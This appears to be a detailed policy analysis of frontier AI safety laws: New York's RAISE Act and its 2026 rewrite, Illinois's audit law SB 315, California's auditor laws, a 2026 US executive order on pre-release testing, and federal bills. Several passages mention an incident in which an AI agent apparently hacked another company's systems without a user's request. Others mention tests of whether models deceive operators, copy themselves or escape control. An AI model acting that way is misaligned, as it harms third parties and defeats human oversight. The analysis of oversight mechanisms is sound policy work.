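Carnegie acknowledges much of this in its recommendations. It wants California to strengthen the supply of evaluation and assessment, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. It also says that early decisions about how much detail frameworks should include, which companies the law covers, and how officials sort incident reports will shape the system for years.

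By 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on whom the law should cover. From the same date, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly, anonymised report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If the office keeps to its reading of the threshold, its first report may leave out the Hugging Face hack.

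## New York's RAISE Act: as passed in 2025 and as rewritten in 2026

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, more than three months before California enacted SB 53, a considerably weaker law. The New York bill would have required the biggest developers to test frontier models under a written procedure, keep records that let others repeat the tests, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature rewrite it. She signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of the new text comes from SB 53, but it sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and adds a register of developers and a state office to run the system.

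### The bill that passed in June 2025

State senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored the bill. As passed, New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, the same thresholds as SB 1047. It also covered distilled models, which learn from a larger model's outputs, if the computation for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. Distillation can pass on many of a large model's abilities with far less computation, so a compute threshold alone could miss these models.

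The duties applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on computation for such models. They had to guard against the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage. This covered only harm from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that committed a serious crime with no meaningful human intervention.

Before deploying a model, a developer had to:

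1. write, implement and publish a safety and security protocol, with some redactions;
2. give the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division a nearly complete copy if they asked;
3. record its tests and results, where reasonably possible, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the testing procedure;
4. put in place safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The protocol had to describe in detail a testing procedure that covered whether people could misuse or modify the model, whether it could evade control, and whether more computing power, other software or its use in building another frontier model would make it more dangerous. Shevlane and colleagues proposed similar questions for evaluators in 2023, but the bill didn't name particular tests or require outsiders to do the testing. It also didn't expressly entitle anyone to see the test records, so their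 value would have been limited until a lawsuit began.

The bill barred a developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. As in SB 1047, deploying included the developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance.

The bill went further on enforcement than SB 1047, whose final version allowed most fines only after harm or an imminent danger. New York's Attorney General could have sought fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, even if nobody was hurt, and a court order to stop the violation.

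### Whether the bill required an audit

eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* lists third-party audits among the requirements of the bill that passed, but the bill's text contains no such requirement.

The mistake probably comes from an earlier version. The New York State Assembly's bill, as printed on 5 March 2025, required every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year to check its compliance, and to publish a redacted copy of the report. The Senate's first version, printed on 27 March, still referred to an audit report, as the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* shows. According to Plural Policy, a site that tracks bills, the Assembly reprinted its bill on 16 May and again on 9 June. The 9 June text does not require an audit, so legislators dropped the requirement between late March and early June,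 months before Hochul negotiated her changes.

They also dropped protection for employees who report dangers, and a requirement that newcomers publish a basic safety protocol before training their first frontier model. The March version had capped fines at 5% of what a developer had spent on computation for its frontier models, and 15% for later violations. The June text replaced these limits with $10 million and $30 million, which is what the March version would have allowed for a developer that had spent $200 million. A developer that had spent $2 billion would have faced March limits of $100 million and $300 million.

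### The case against the bill

*Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a coalition letter published by the R Street Institute, made two main complaints. It argued that developers improve models through rapid testing and refinement, and that rigid requirements before deployment would have them filling in checklists that technical progress would soon make useless. It also objected to holding developers responsible for what other people did with their models, even through products that others had built on them.

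The first complaint is weaker because developers would have written their own testing procedures, rather than following a checklist prescribed by the bill, and would have had to review them every year as capabilities and industry practice changed. Legislators did respond to the second complaint. Under the March version, a harm done by somebody else counted if the developer had made it substantially easier or more likely. Under the June version, it counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was a foreseeable result, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

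*New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, from the Reason Foundation, objected that the Attorney General would have extraordinary discretion to decide what counted as an "unreasonable risk." Strictly, a court would have decided, but few companies would want to be the first to argue the point with $10 million at stake, so the Attorney General's opinion would have mattered a great deal in practice.

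### Hochul's rewrite

New York governors can sign a bill after agreeing with legislators on "chapter amendments", changes that the legislature then passes as a separate law. City & State New York (2025) reported that Hochul first proposed replacing nearly the whole bill with the wording of SB 53.

In her approval memorandum, Governor Hochul complained that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). She wrote that the agreed changes included a duty to publish frameworks with standardised criteria. She also wanted a "unified benchmark" with California, according to Government Technology.

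Hochul's concern about specificity was reasonable, because the bill didn't define "unreasonable risk" or "appropriate" safeguards. The rewrite removes the duties that depended on those terms instead of defining them, and its testing provisions are less specific than the ones they replaced.

The case for matching California is better, because a company that works in both states can write one framework and one report for each model. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had opposed the bill, welcomed the similarity after Hochul signed it.

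The sponsors did not get their original bill restored, but they negotiated some additions to the California text. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes these additions as wins for the legislators, and Gounardes's announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, presents them as protections that California lacks.

A bill he introduced in the New York State Senate (2026) on 15 May, seven weeks after Hochul signed the rewrite, shows more clearly what he still thought was missing. It would make large developers hire an outside verifier every year to check whether they had followed their frameworks, whether their redactions were proper and whether their public statements matched the findings. From 2029, the verifier would need state accreditation. The bill would bring back a compliance audit, which Illinois's SB 315 also requires,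 but it would not bring back the testing procedure or the bar on release.

### What the rewrite removed

The amendment, New York Assembly bill A9449, repeals the 2025 text and replaces it. By its own terms the old text should have taken effect on 19 March 2026, ninety days after Hochul signed it, so it may technically have been in force for about eight days.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Rewritten in 2026 |
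|---|---|---|
| Models | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million, plus some distilled models | Above 10^26 operations, whatever the cost |
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computation | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Size of harm | At least 100 people or $1 billion | More than 50 people or $1 billion, in a single incident |
| Testing | A detailed testing procedure | A description of how the developer sets and assesses capability thresholds |
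| Test records | Detailed enough for others to repeat the procedure | No equivalent |
| Safeguards | Must prevent unreasonable risk | Must match the developer's own framework |
| Release despite unreasonable risk | Forbidden | No equivalent |
| The developer's own use of a model | Same duties as release | Summaries of any risk assessments, sent to the state |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
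| Court orders | The Attorney General may seek them | Not mentioned |

Everything in the right-hand column follows SB 53 except the higher fine for repeat violations. As in California, a company could now release a model after very superficial tests, as long as its framework promised nothing more. Under the June text, the state could have asked a court to find that such a release created an unreasonable risk.

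Companies still want to decide for themselves whether to release a model. At a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google would not promise to automatically block the release of a model that had not passed independent safety tests, according to a Taiwanese news report, 張's *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (2026).

The definition of a reportable incident also narrowed. The June bill covered theft of model weights, failures of important controls, and a model acting without a user's request, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. An agent that broke into another company's computers without a user's request would have fitted this definition fairly easily. The rewrite uses California's four kinds of incident, and California officials decided that the Hugging Face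 hack was not one of them. If New York officials interpret the wording the same way, the state's shorter reporting deadline would not apply to a similar hack.

The rewrite did improve some things. Because it dropped the cost condition, a model can no longer fall outside the law just because computing gets cheaper. Large developers must also now publish the same summaries of their assessments and results that California requires, whereas the June bill required developers to publish their protocols but not their results.

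### Where New York is stricter than California

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The clock starts when the developer decides that an incident has happened, or earlier if it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company can't gain time by leaving its investigation unfinished. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that the public won't see these reports, because the state's public records law doesn't apply to them.

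The two states' frameworks cover the same ten subjects, but California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each one, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A statement that the company uses outside testers where appropriate might satisfy California's wording but not New York's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* nevertheless describes the frameworks as identical.

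New York also has more control than California over the quarterly summaries on internal use. A large developer can follow a different schedule only if the state agrees. Officials may share the summaries with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. SB 53 has no comparable provision for sharing them. However, New York did not copy California's whistleblower protections.

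The most unusual addition is a registration requirement. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the cost of administering the law. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years. The threshold for a publicly traded company is 50%, so most publicly traded companies will have no owners to list.

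Like the licence that Anderljung and colleagues discussed in 2023, this requirement applies even to development. But the statement covers who owns and runs the company, not whether its models are safe, and the section sets no safety standard that an applicant could fail. The specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer.

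### The new office and its portal

The law creates the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. In September 2026, DIGIT got its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, formerly the top lawyer at the software company Theta Lake (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

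DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Only her office can sue for the larger fines.

On the day the portal opened, Hochul also announced a research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). 張 reports that the centre is meant to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks, drawing on more than 80 researchers across the state. This could give New York some of the external evaluation that its law doesn't require. However, the RAISE Act doesn't require developers to give the centre any access.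 Without a company's agreement, the researchers could test only what its customers can use, and only after release.

### Whether rules could bring testing back

DIGIT can write binding rules, a power that no California agency has under SB 53's main provisions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the authority broad. The New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) lets the office adopt rules as needed to implement the law and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". Its examples are information after an incident, plans and protocols for sharing, and sending frameworks to the office. The law otherwise requires companies only to publish their frameworks. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* assumes that DIGIT will receive companies'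 safety documents directly, but DIGIT would have to adopt a rule to require this for frameworks.

The office could do a good deal with disclosure rules alone. It could require companies to publish which tests they ran, how many attempts the model got, whether testers used a version without safeguards and how long outside testers had access. It could also specify what "in detail" means for the part of a framework about capability thresholds. A company would then have to describe a testing method and would break the law if it didn't follow it. This would put fairly strong indirect pressure on companies to test, although they could still describe a weak method.

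A rule that required particular tests, or forbade release after a bad result, would be much harder to defend. The section mentions reporting and publication but not testing, and a company challenging the rule would point out that the legislature included a testing procedure and a restriction on release in the 2025 text, then repealed both. DIGIT's best reply would be that a framework must provide for assessing catastrophic risks, as in California, and that nobody can properly assess a model without testing it. Even if a court agreed, that argument would probably support only a basic duty to test.

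Spangler reported in September that Hochul had suggested the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". That suggestion has the same problem, because the rulemaking section doesn't mention new safeguards. From January 2028, DIGIT must also publish a yearly report, in which it can recommend changes to the law. It could use the report to ask the legislature for a testing duty, which would be much safer legally than trying to create one by rule.

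## Illinois's SB 315: an independent audit of safety commitments

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers' safety work. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 2028, every large developer must hire an independent auditor each year to report on whether the developer has followed its own safety framework and the law's disclosure rules. SB 1047 and early drafts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act also contained audit requirements, but none of those requirements became law. SB 315 requires less than its publicity suggests, because the auditor doesn't have to test any models.

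### What Illinois took from the other states

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes most of its text from SB 53. It has the same thresholds for models and large developers and the same definition of catastrophic risk. A developer's framework covers the same ten subjects and, as in California, only has to describe how the developer "approaches" them. Illinois also protects whistleblowers, which New York's law does not.

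Illinois took the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, the fines of up to $3 million and the register of large developers from New York's law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) also compares the three laws, but it describes New York's as having a $100 million cost condition and a threshold of 100 casualties, which both come from the 2025 text that New York has since repealed.

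SB 315 sets no minimum standard for testing and no condition that a model must meet before release, so the weak tests that would satisfy SB 53 would also satisfy SB 315. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, when registration begins. The duties to have a framework and an audit begin a year later.

### The audit, step by step

A large developer must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large, if that is later. An auditor who started work that January would have little to check, because the duty to follow a framework also begins on 1 January 2028. The law sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

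The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. Illinois doesn't forbid other conflicts of interest, but the auditor must disclose them in its report. The EU Code goes further and requires outside evaluators to be operationally and managerially independent as well. The Illinois auditor must also be competent, which includes having experience "employing or contracting with" people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could probably qualify by working with specialists.

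The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the law. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions make sense for documents that describe how a model might help with a weapon, but applying them strictly would make a long technical review difficult.

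The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for better compliance;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has put senior people in charge and given them enough power;
- the audit's methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed;
- the names of the people involved, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages them;
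- the lead auditor's signature.

The audit in SB 315 covers compliance with "this Section", meaning Section 10, which deals with the framework, transparency reports, summaries on internal use, redactions and misleading statements. The duties to report incidents to the state and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections, though an auditor could still check whether a company followed its own framework's procedure for responding to incidents. Levi and colleagues and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) both describe the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the whole Act.

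Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Officials can also request access to the report, again "with redactions". The developer makes the redactions but must explain them as far as it safely can. The law exempts unredacted audit reports the state holds from public records requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation.

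A developer that skips the audit faces a fine. If the audit finds that the developer didn't follow its own framework, the Attorney General can seek a fine for that as well. The audit clause doesn't require the developer to adopt the auditor's recommendations or to delay a release because of them.

### Whether an auditor can judge the tests

In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues proposed that outside auditors examine both the model itself and the developer's risk assessment, including whether the evidence supported the assessment's conclusions. The Illinois compliance audit mainly checks whether a developer did what it promised.

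Suppose a developer promises in its framework that specialists will spend 200 hours trying to get a new model to carry out cyberattacks, with ten attempts at each task. The auditor reads the logs and finds that the specialists spent 120 hours and made three attempts at each task. If the auditor considers this shortfall material, as it surely would, its report must describe it.

Now suppose the specialists did everything the developer promised in its framework, but tested a version of the model that refused most of the tasks. The test would show very little about what the model can do. If the framework didn't specify which version to test, the developer kept its promise and the auditor has no deviation to report.

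An ambitious auditor would still have some ways to judge the developer's tests. The best is probably the ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which is in Section 10 and therefore part of the audit. If the developer announced that its model posed no serious risk of autonomous cyberattacks, the auditor would have to consider whether that was misleading, and could hardly do so without judging the test behind it. The developer could, however, rely on the same good-faith exception as in California.

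The framework's wording also affects how much the auditor has to judge. An auditor can check a promise of 200 hours of elicitation by counting the hours, but has to form a view on how good the elicitation was if the company promised that it would be "state-of-the-art". Companies' lawyers will presumably take this into account when they draft frameworks.

Section 17 also suggests a broader audit. It lets developers comply by following an equivalent federal rule, if the state designates one. To qualify, the federal rule must require independent audits of a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks", and these audits must be at least substantially equivalent to what Illinois requires. This sounds more like the audit of risk assessments that the 2023 paper proposed, and the drafters may have believed they had required one. But the audit clause itself mentions only compliance, and a court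 would probably give that more weight.

Access is a bigger obstacle. "Materials" could well include test logs and transcripts, which might be enough to expose a bad test. But the word probably doesn't cover use of the model, so an auditor could not insist on repeating a test to check the result. The audit also doesn't have to come before a release, so a company could release a badly tested model in February 2029 and publish the auditor's criticism the following winter.

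*Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the law's audits as confirming whether companies comply with their own standards. This is more accurate than DLA Piper's (2026) description, "third-party audits of artificial intelligence (AI) models", or the reference to independent inspections of AI systems in the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*.

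In June 2026, Anthropic published a proposal that is much closer to the 2023 idea. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on auditors, quotes the proposal at length.

| | Auditor under SB 315 | Evaluator in Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Not mentioned | The developer's most capable models |
| Access to documents | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Unredacted risk report and system cards |
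| Questions to the developer | Not mentioned | The developer must give reasonable answers |
| Main question | Did the developer substantially comply? | Is the risk report rigorous, and are its main claims right? |
| Who publishes the findings | The developer, with redactions | The evaluator, without disclosing confidential information |

An evaluator with those powers could report that a company had underestimated the risk even though it followed its framework perfectly, but the Illinois auditor has no clear duty to report this.

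### Support and opposition

The House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it, according to the Daily Herald's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez said that "enforceable accountability" mattered more as models grew more powerful. Two years earlier, Anthropic had objected to parts of SB 1047's auditing rules.

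The *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), an earlier bill from SB 315's sponsor, Representative Daniel Didech, already proposed a yearly audit of whether a developer had complied with its own protocol. There is therefore little sign that the companies supporting SB 315 had talked legislators out of a stronger audit. Legislators did later amend SB 315 in response to Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state agency and Secure AI, a nonprofit that supported the audit. The amendments clarified the auditor's qualifications and the report's contents, and added protection for confidential information. Legislators also moved the start from 2027 to 2028.

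Trade groups for the rest of the industry asked Pritzker to veto the bill. Writing for NetChoice, Bos (2026) argued in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the audit could not be carried out because no auditing standards for frontier model safety existed. If Pritzker would not veto the bill, she wanted him to strike the audit clause. TechNet, another trade group, told a committee that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards.

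As Bos points out, the law refers to "generally accepted auditing standards" without naming any, and it creates no way to certify auditors. But an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised without an agreed standard of model safety. Accountants already have professional standards for checking companies' claims about matters other than their accounts. Bos's objection is stronger when the commitments in a company's framework are vague, because two competent auditors could disagree about whether the company kept them.

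Her warning about startups is less convincing, since the audit applies only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. She also predicted that development would move to more hospitable states. But moving its engineers might not help a company that still sold its model in Illinois, because the law's registration rule applies to anyone who develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there.

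The Computer & Communications Industry Association's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) made a more moderate case. It argued that Illinois should follow Virginia, which had ordered a study of whether independent verification was feasible. The state would first find out whether credible auditors existed, what standards they would use and whether they needed licences. These are sensible questions, and SB 315 does not assign any state body to answer them before 2028. The counterargument is that few firms will invest in learning to audit frontier developers until those developers have to hire auditors.

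### California's laws on auditors

California, by contrast, enacted two laws on 9 September 2026 that govern who may audit AI but don't require any developer to have an audit.

SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a category of "independent verification organizations", which the enacted text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) defines as auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system or model. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will choose them, check their independence and remove those that fall short. The law expressly says that no developer has to hire one.

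McNerney's bill originally gave developers a strong reason to volunteer. The versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that a certificate from an approved body would at first have been a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later version weakened this to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit that followed an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case. Companies therefore can't gain immunity through a certificate from an auditor they chose, but they also have less reason to seek certification.

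AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, regulates compliance auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out an audit of the internal controls that California law requires for an AI system without joining a public register. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the rules for registered auditors, which are considerably stricter than those in Illinois:

- they can't audit work they materially designed, developed or carried out for the company;
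- they can't assign someone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months;
- nobody working on an audit may negotiate for a job with the company;
- their reports must disclose material gaps in the evidence or access they had.

Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead of most of these rules. The register seems to cover only audits under California law, so it probably won't apply to an audit done for Illinois.

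The governor's expert group recommended third-party evaluations, but SB 813 only identifies people who could do them. McNerney's office said in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that the law codified a main recommendation of the group. MLex (2026) more accurately describes the two laws as a first step towards future audit requirements.

### Whether enough auditors exist

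Most of the evidence on the supply of auditors comes from interested parties. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, TechCA and CCIA called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". The Consumer Technology Association told SB 315's Senate sponsor that a sufficient market of qualified auditors did not yet exist. Didech replied that lawmakers had looked into this and found a "developing robust ecosystem", according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Neither side seems to have published a count of firms that could do the audits.

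Latham & Watkins says that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence. The firm expects this to limit the pool of qualified auditors significantly at first, and advises developers to start looking now.

Illinois doesn't need many auditors. In 2024 the US Commerce Department estimated that at most 15 companies would exceed its reporting thresholds, which included the same 10^26 operations as the Illinois law. Even if that number has since doubled, and all of those companies earn more than $500 million, a few teams could do the yearly audits. The law lets accountants bring in safety specialists, so no single profession has to supply all the expertise. By 2028 there will probably be enough people to check whether companies kept their safety commitments.

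Finding enough people to test the models is harder. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack used about $400,000 of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, on the website of McNerney's office. METR did the work with a model from the family involved in the attack. The case shows that capable outside investigators exist, but they may need access and money from the company they are investigating. Anthropic's June proposal suggests government or pooled funding to reduce that dependence.

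A small market also makes conflicts of interest more likely, because the organisations that know most about frontier models are often the ones developers already hire to evaluate them. The same organisation could test a developer's model and later, as its Illinois auditor, report on whether the developer had used outside evaluators as its framework promised. AB 1405 would probably forbid this as an audit of the auditor's own work, but SB 315 would clearly require only that the auditor disclose it.

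## Government testing before release: the 2026 US order and the bills in Congress

No state law expressly lets officials test a frontier model. Officials in California, New York and Illinois read what developers write about their own tests, and those in Illinois will also read what auditors write about the developers. In 2026, federal politicians began to consider having the government examine models before release or license others to do it. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, lets developers volunteer for such an examination. By early December, three proposals in Congress would have let the government block dangerous models whether or not their developers had volunteered, but Congress had passed none of them.

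### Why the administration changed course

After revoking Biden's reporting order in January 2025, the Trump administration mostly treated regulation as an obstacle to innovation, and the new order opens by repeating that view. eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* reports that the order followed months of debate inside the administration. The stated reason for the order is that advanced AI makes the country stronger but also raises new national security issues, which agencies need to handle together.

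A model that finds software vulnerabilities for attackers can also find them for defenders, and most of the order is about defence. It directs agencies to secure their networks, sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the discovery and repair of vulnerabilities, and aims to give rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities access to AI security tools. Section 3 covers testing models before release.

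### How the order works

The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

1. The agencies develop classified benchmarks for a model's advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold above which it is a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing is above the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
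3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can improve the security of critical infrastructure.

The order's 30 days are a maximum, whereas Shevlane and colleagues had suggested a minimum in 2023. A developer that gave the government only three days would still comply with the order. The period also comes before the release to trusted partners, so the government may finish testing well before the public gets the model.

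The order doesn't specify what happens if the tests go badly. Officials could advise a company to wait or to add safeguards, but section 3 doesn't require the company to follow that advice. The section also states that it does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so it can't be used to create the licences that Anderljung and colleagues discussed in 2023.

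Biden's order required companies to report their test results but didn't have the government test models before release. Trump's order lets the government do so when companies choose to provide their models. It is also much narrower, because the benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, called the focus on cyber capabilities understandable but had reservations about it for future models.

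Like the European Commission's power to designate models, the NSA's threshold can cover a model that is dangerous despite its modest size. But unlike with a compute threshold, a developer can't calculate in advance whether its model will be covered.

### The case for and against secret benchmarks

Shevlane and colleagues worried in 2023 that developers might train models to pass the tests, and secrecy makes this harder. Classified benchmarks can also use what intelligence agencies know about real attacks. No company could publish this information, or perhaps even learn it.

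But secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the government will share its assessments with developers only "as appropriate", has set itself no deadline for replying, and has given developers few ways to challenge a designation. Outside researchers also can't check whether the benchmarks are sound.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies further weaknesses in the order. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new money. It would concentrate sensitive details about the most capable models in federal computer systems, making those systems an attractive target. Republicans made much the same objection to Biden's order in 2024.

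### What has happened since June

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, and by 3 August the White House had invited companies to review it, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). Most details of how it operates appear not to be public, including which models the NSA has designated and whether any developer has changed or delayed a release because of the tests.

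The arrangement appears less voluntary than the order suggests. The Congressional Research Service notes that by early July the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The disclaimer about licensing limits only what officials can do under section 3, so it doesn't prevent them from using other powers. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) said that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

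That passing remark in a newsletter doesn't prove that companies now need permission. But a company that has seen the government make a competitor withdraw a model has a good reason to offer its own for testing before release. If American developers do this, they may face something like a licence without the usual protections of a licensing law, such as a published standard, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal.

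The administration has also asked companies to arrange outside checks themselves. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which includes independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the commitment as a continuation of self-regulation.

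The September text contained no dates. The White House published some on 3 December, after the companies met with its AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

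If the companies keep these promises, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. But the commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

### The US and UK testing institutes

Both governments were testing models by agreement before the 2026 order. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 that gave it access to their major new models before and after public release. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) now does this work. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

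Britain set up its own institute in 2023, now called the AI Security Institute, which also depends on companies' cooperation. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. These tests showed that government staff can examine a frontier model before the public gets it, but a company could still refuse access or release the model regardless of the findings.

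Britain still has no statute on frontier models. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In a speech on 30 November, which the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

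An international agreement could stop companies from avoiding British rules by developing their models elsewhere. But for now, the AI Security Institute has no legal right to test a model if its developer refuses.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the first of the recent federal proposals on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require every developer of an advanced AI system to take part in testing by the Department of Energy. The department could demand the model's code, weights and training data, which makes the bill one of the most demanding of these proposals about access. A developer that didn't comply couldn't release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million for each day of the violation.

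The department would use red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers and arrange classified third-party assessments where feasible. It would also study whether systems deceive their operators, copy themselves or escape human control. Propensity evaluations would therefore have a more explicit role than in any of the US state laws.

However, the bill would ban release only if the developer doesn't cooperate, and a model wouldn't have to pass any test. A company could hand over everything, receive a report that its model was extremely dangerous, and release it without breaking this law. Under the bill, testing is a way to gather evidence for later rules. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight, including options for licensing.

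The bill contains no clause that overrides state laws. It had not advanced since its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

### The Great American AI Act draft

In June 2026, two days after Trump signed his order, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill overriding state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the announcement of the hacking capabilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, motivated her to join him.

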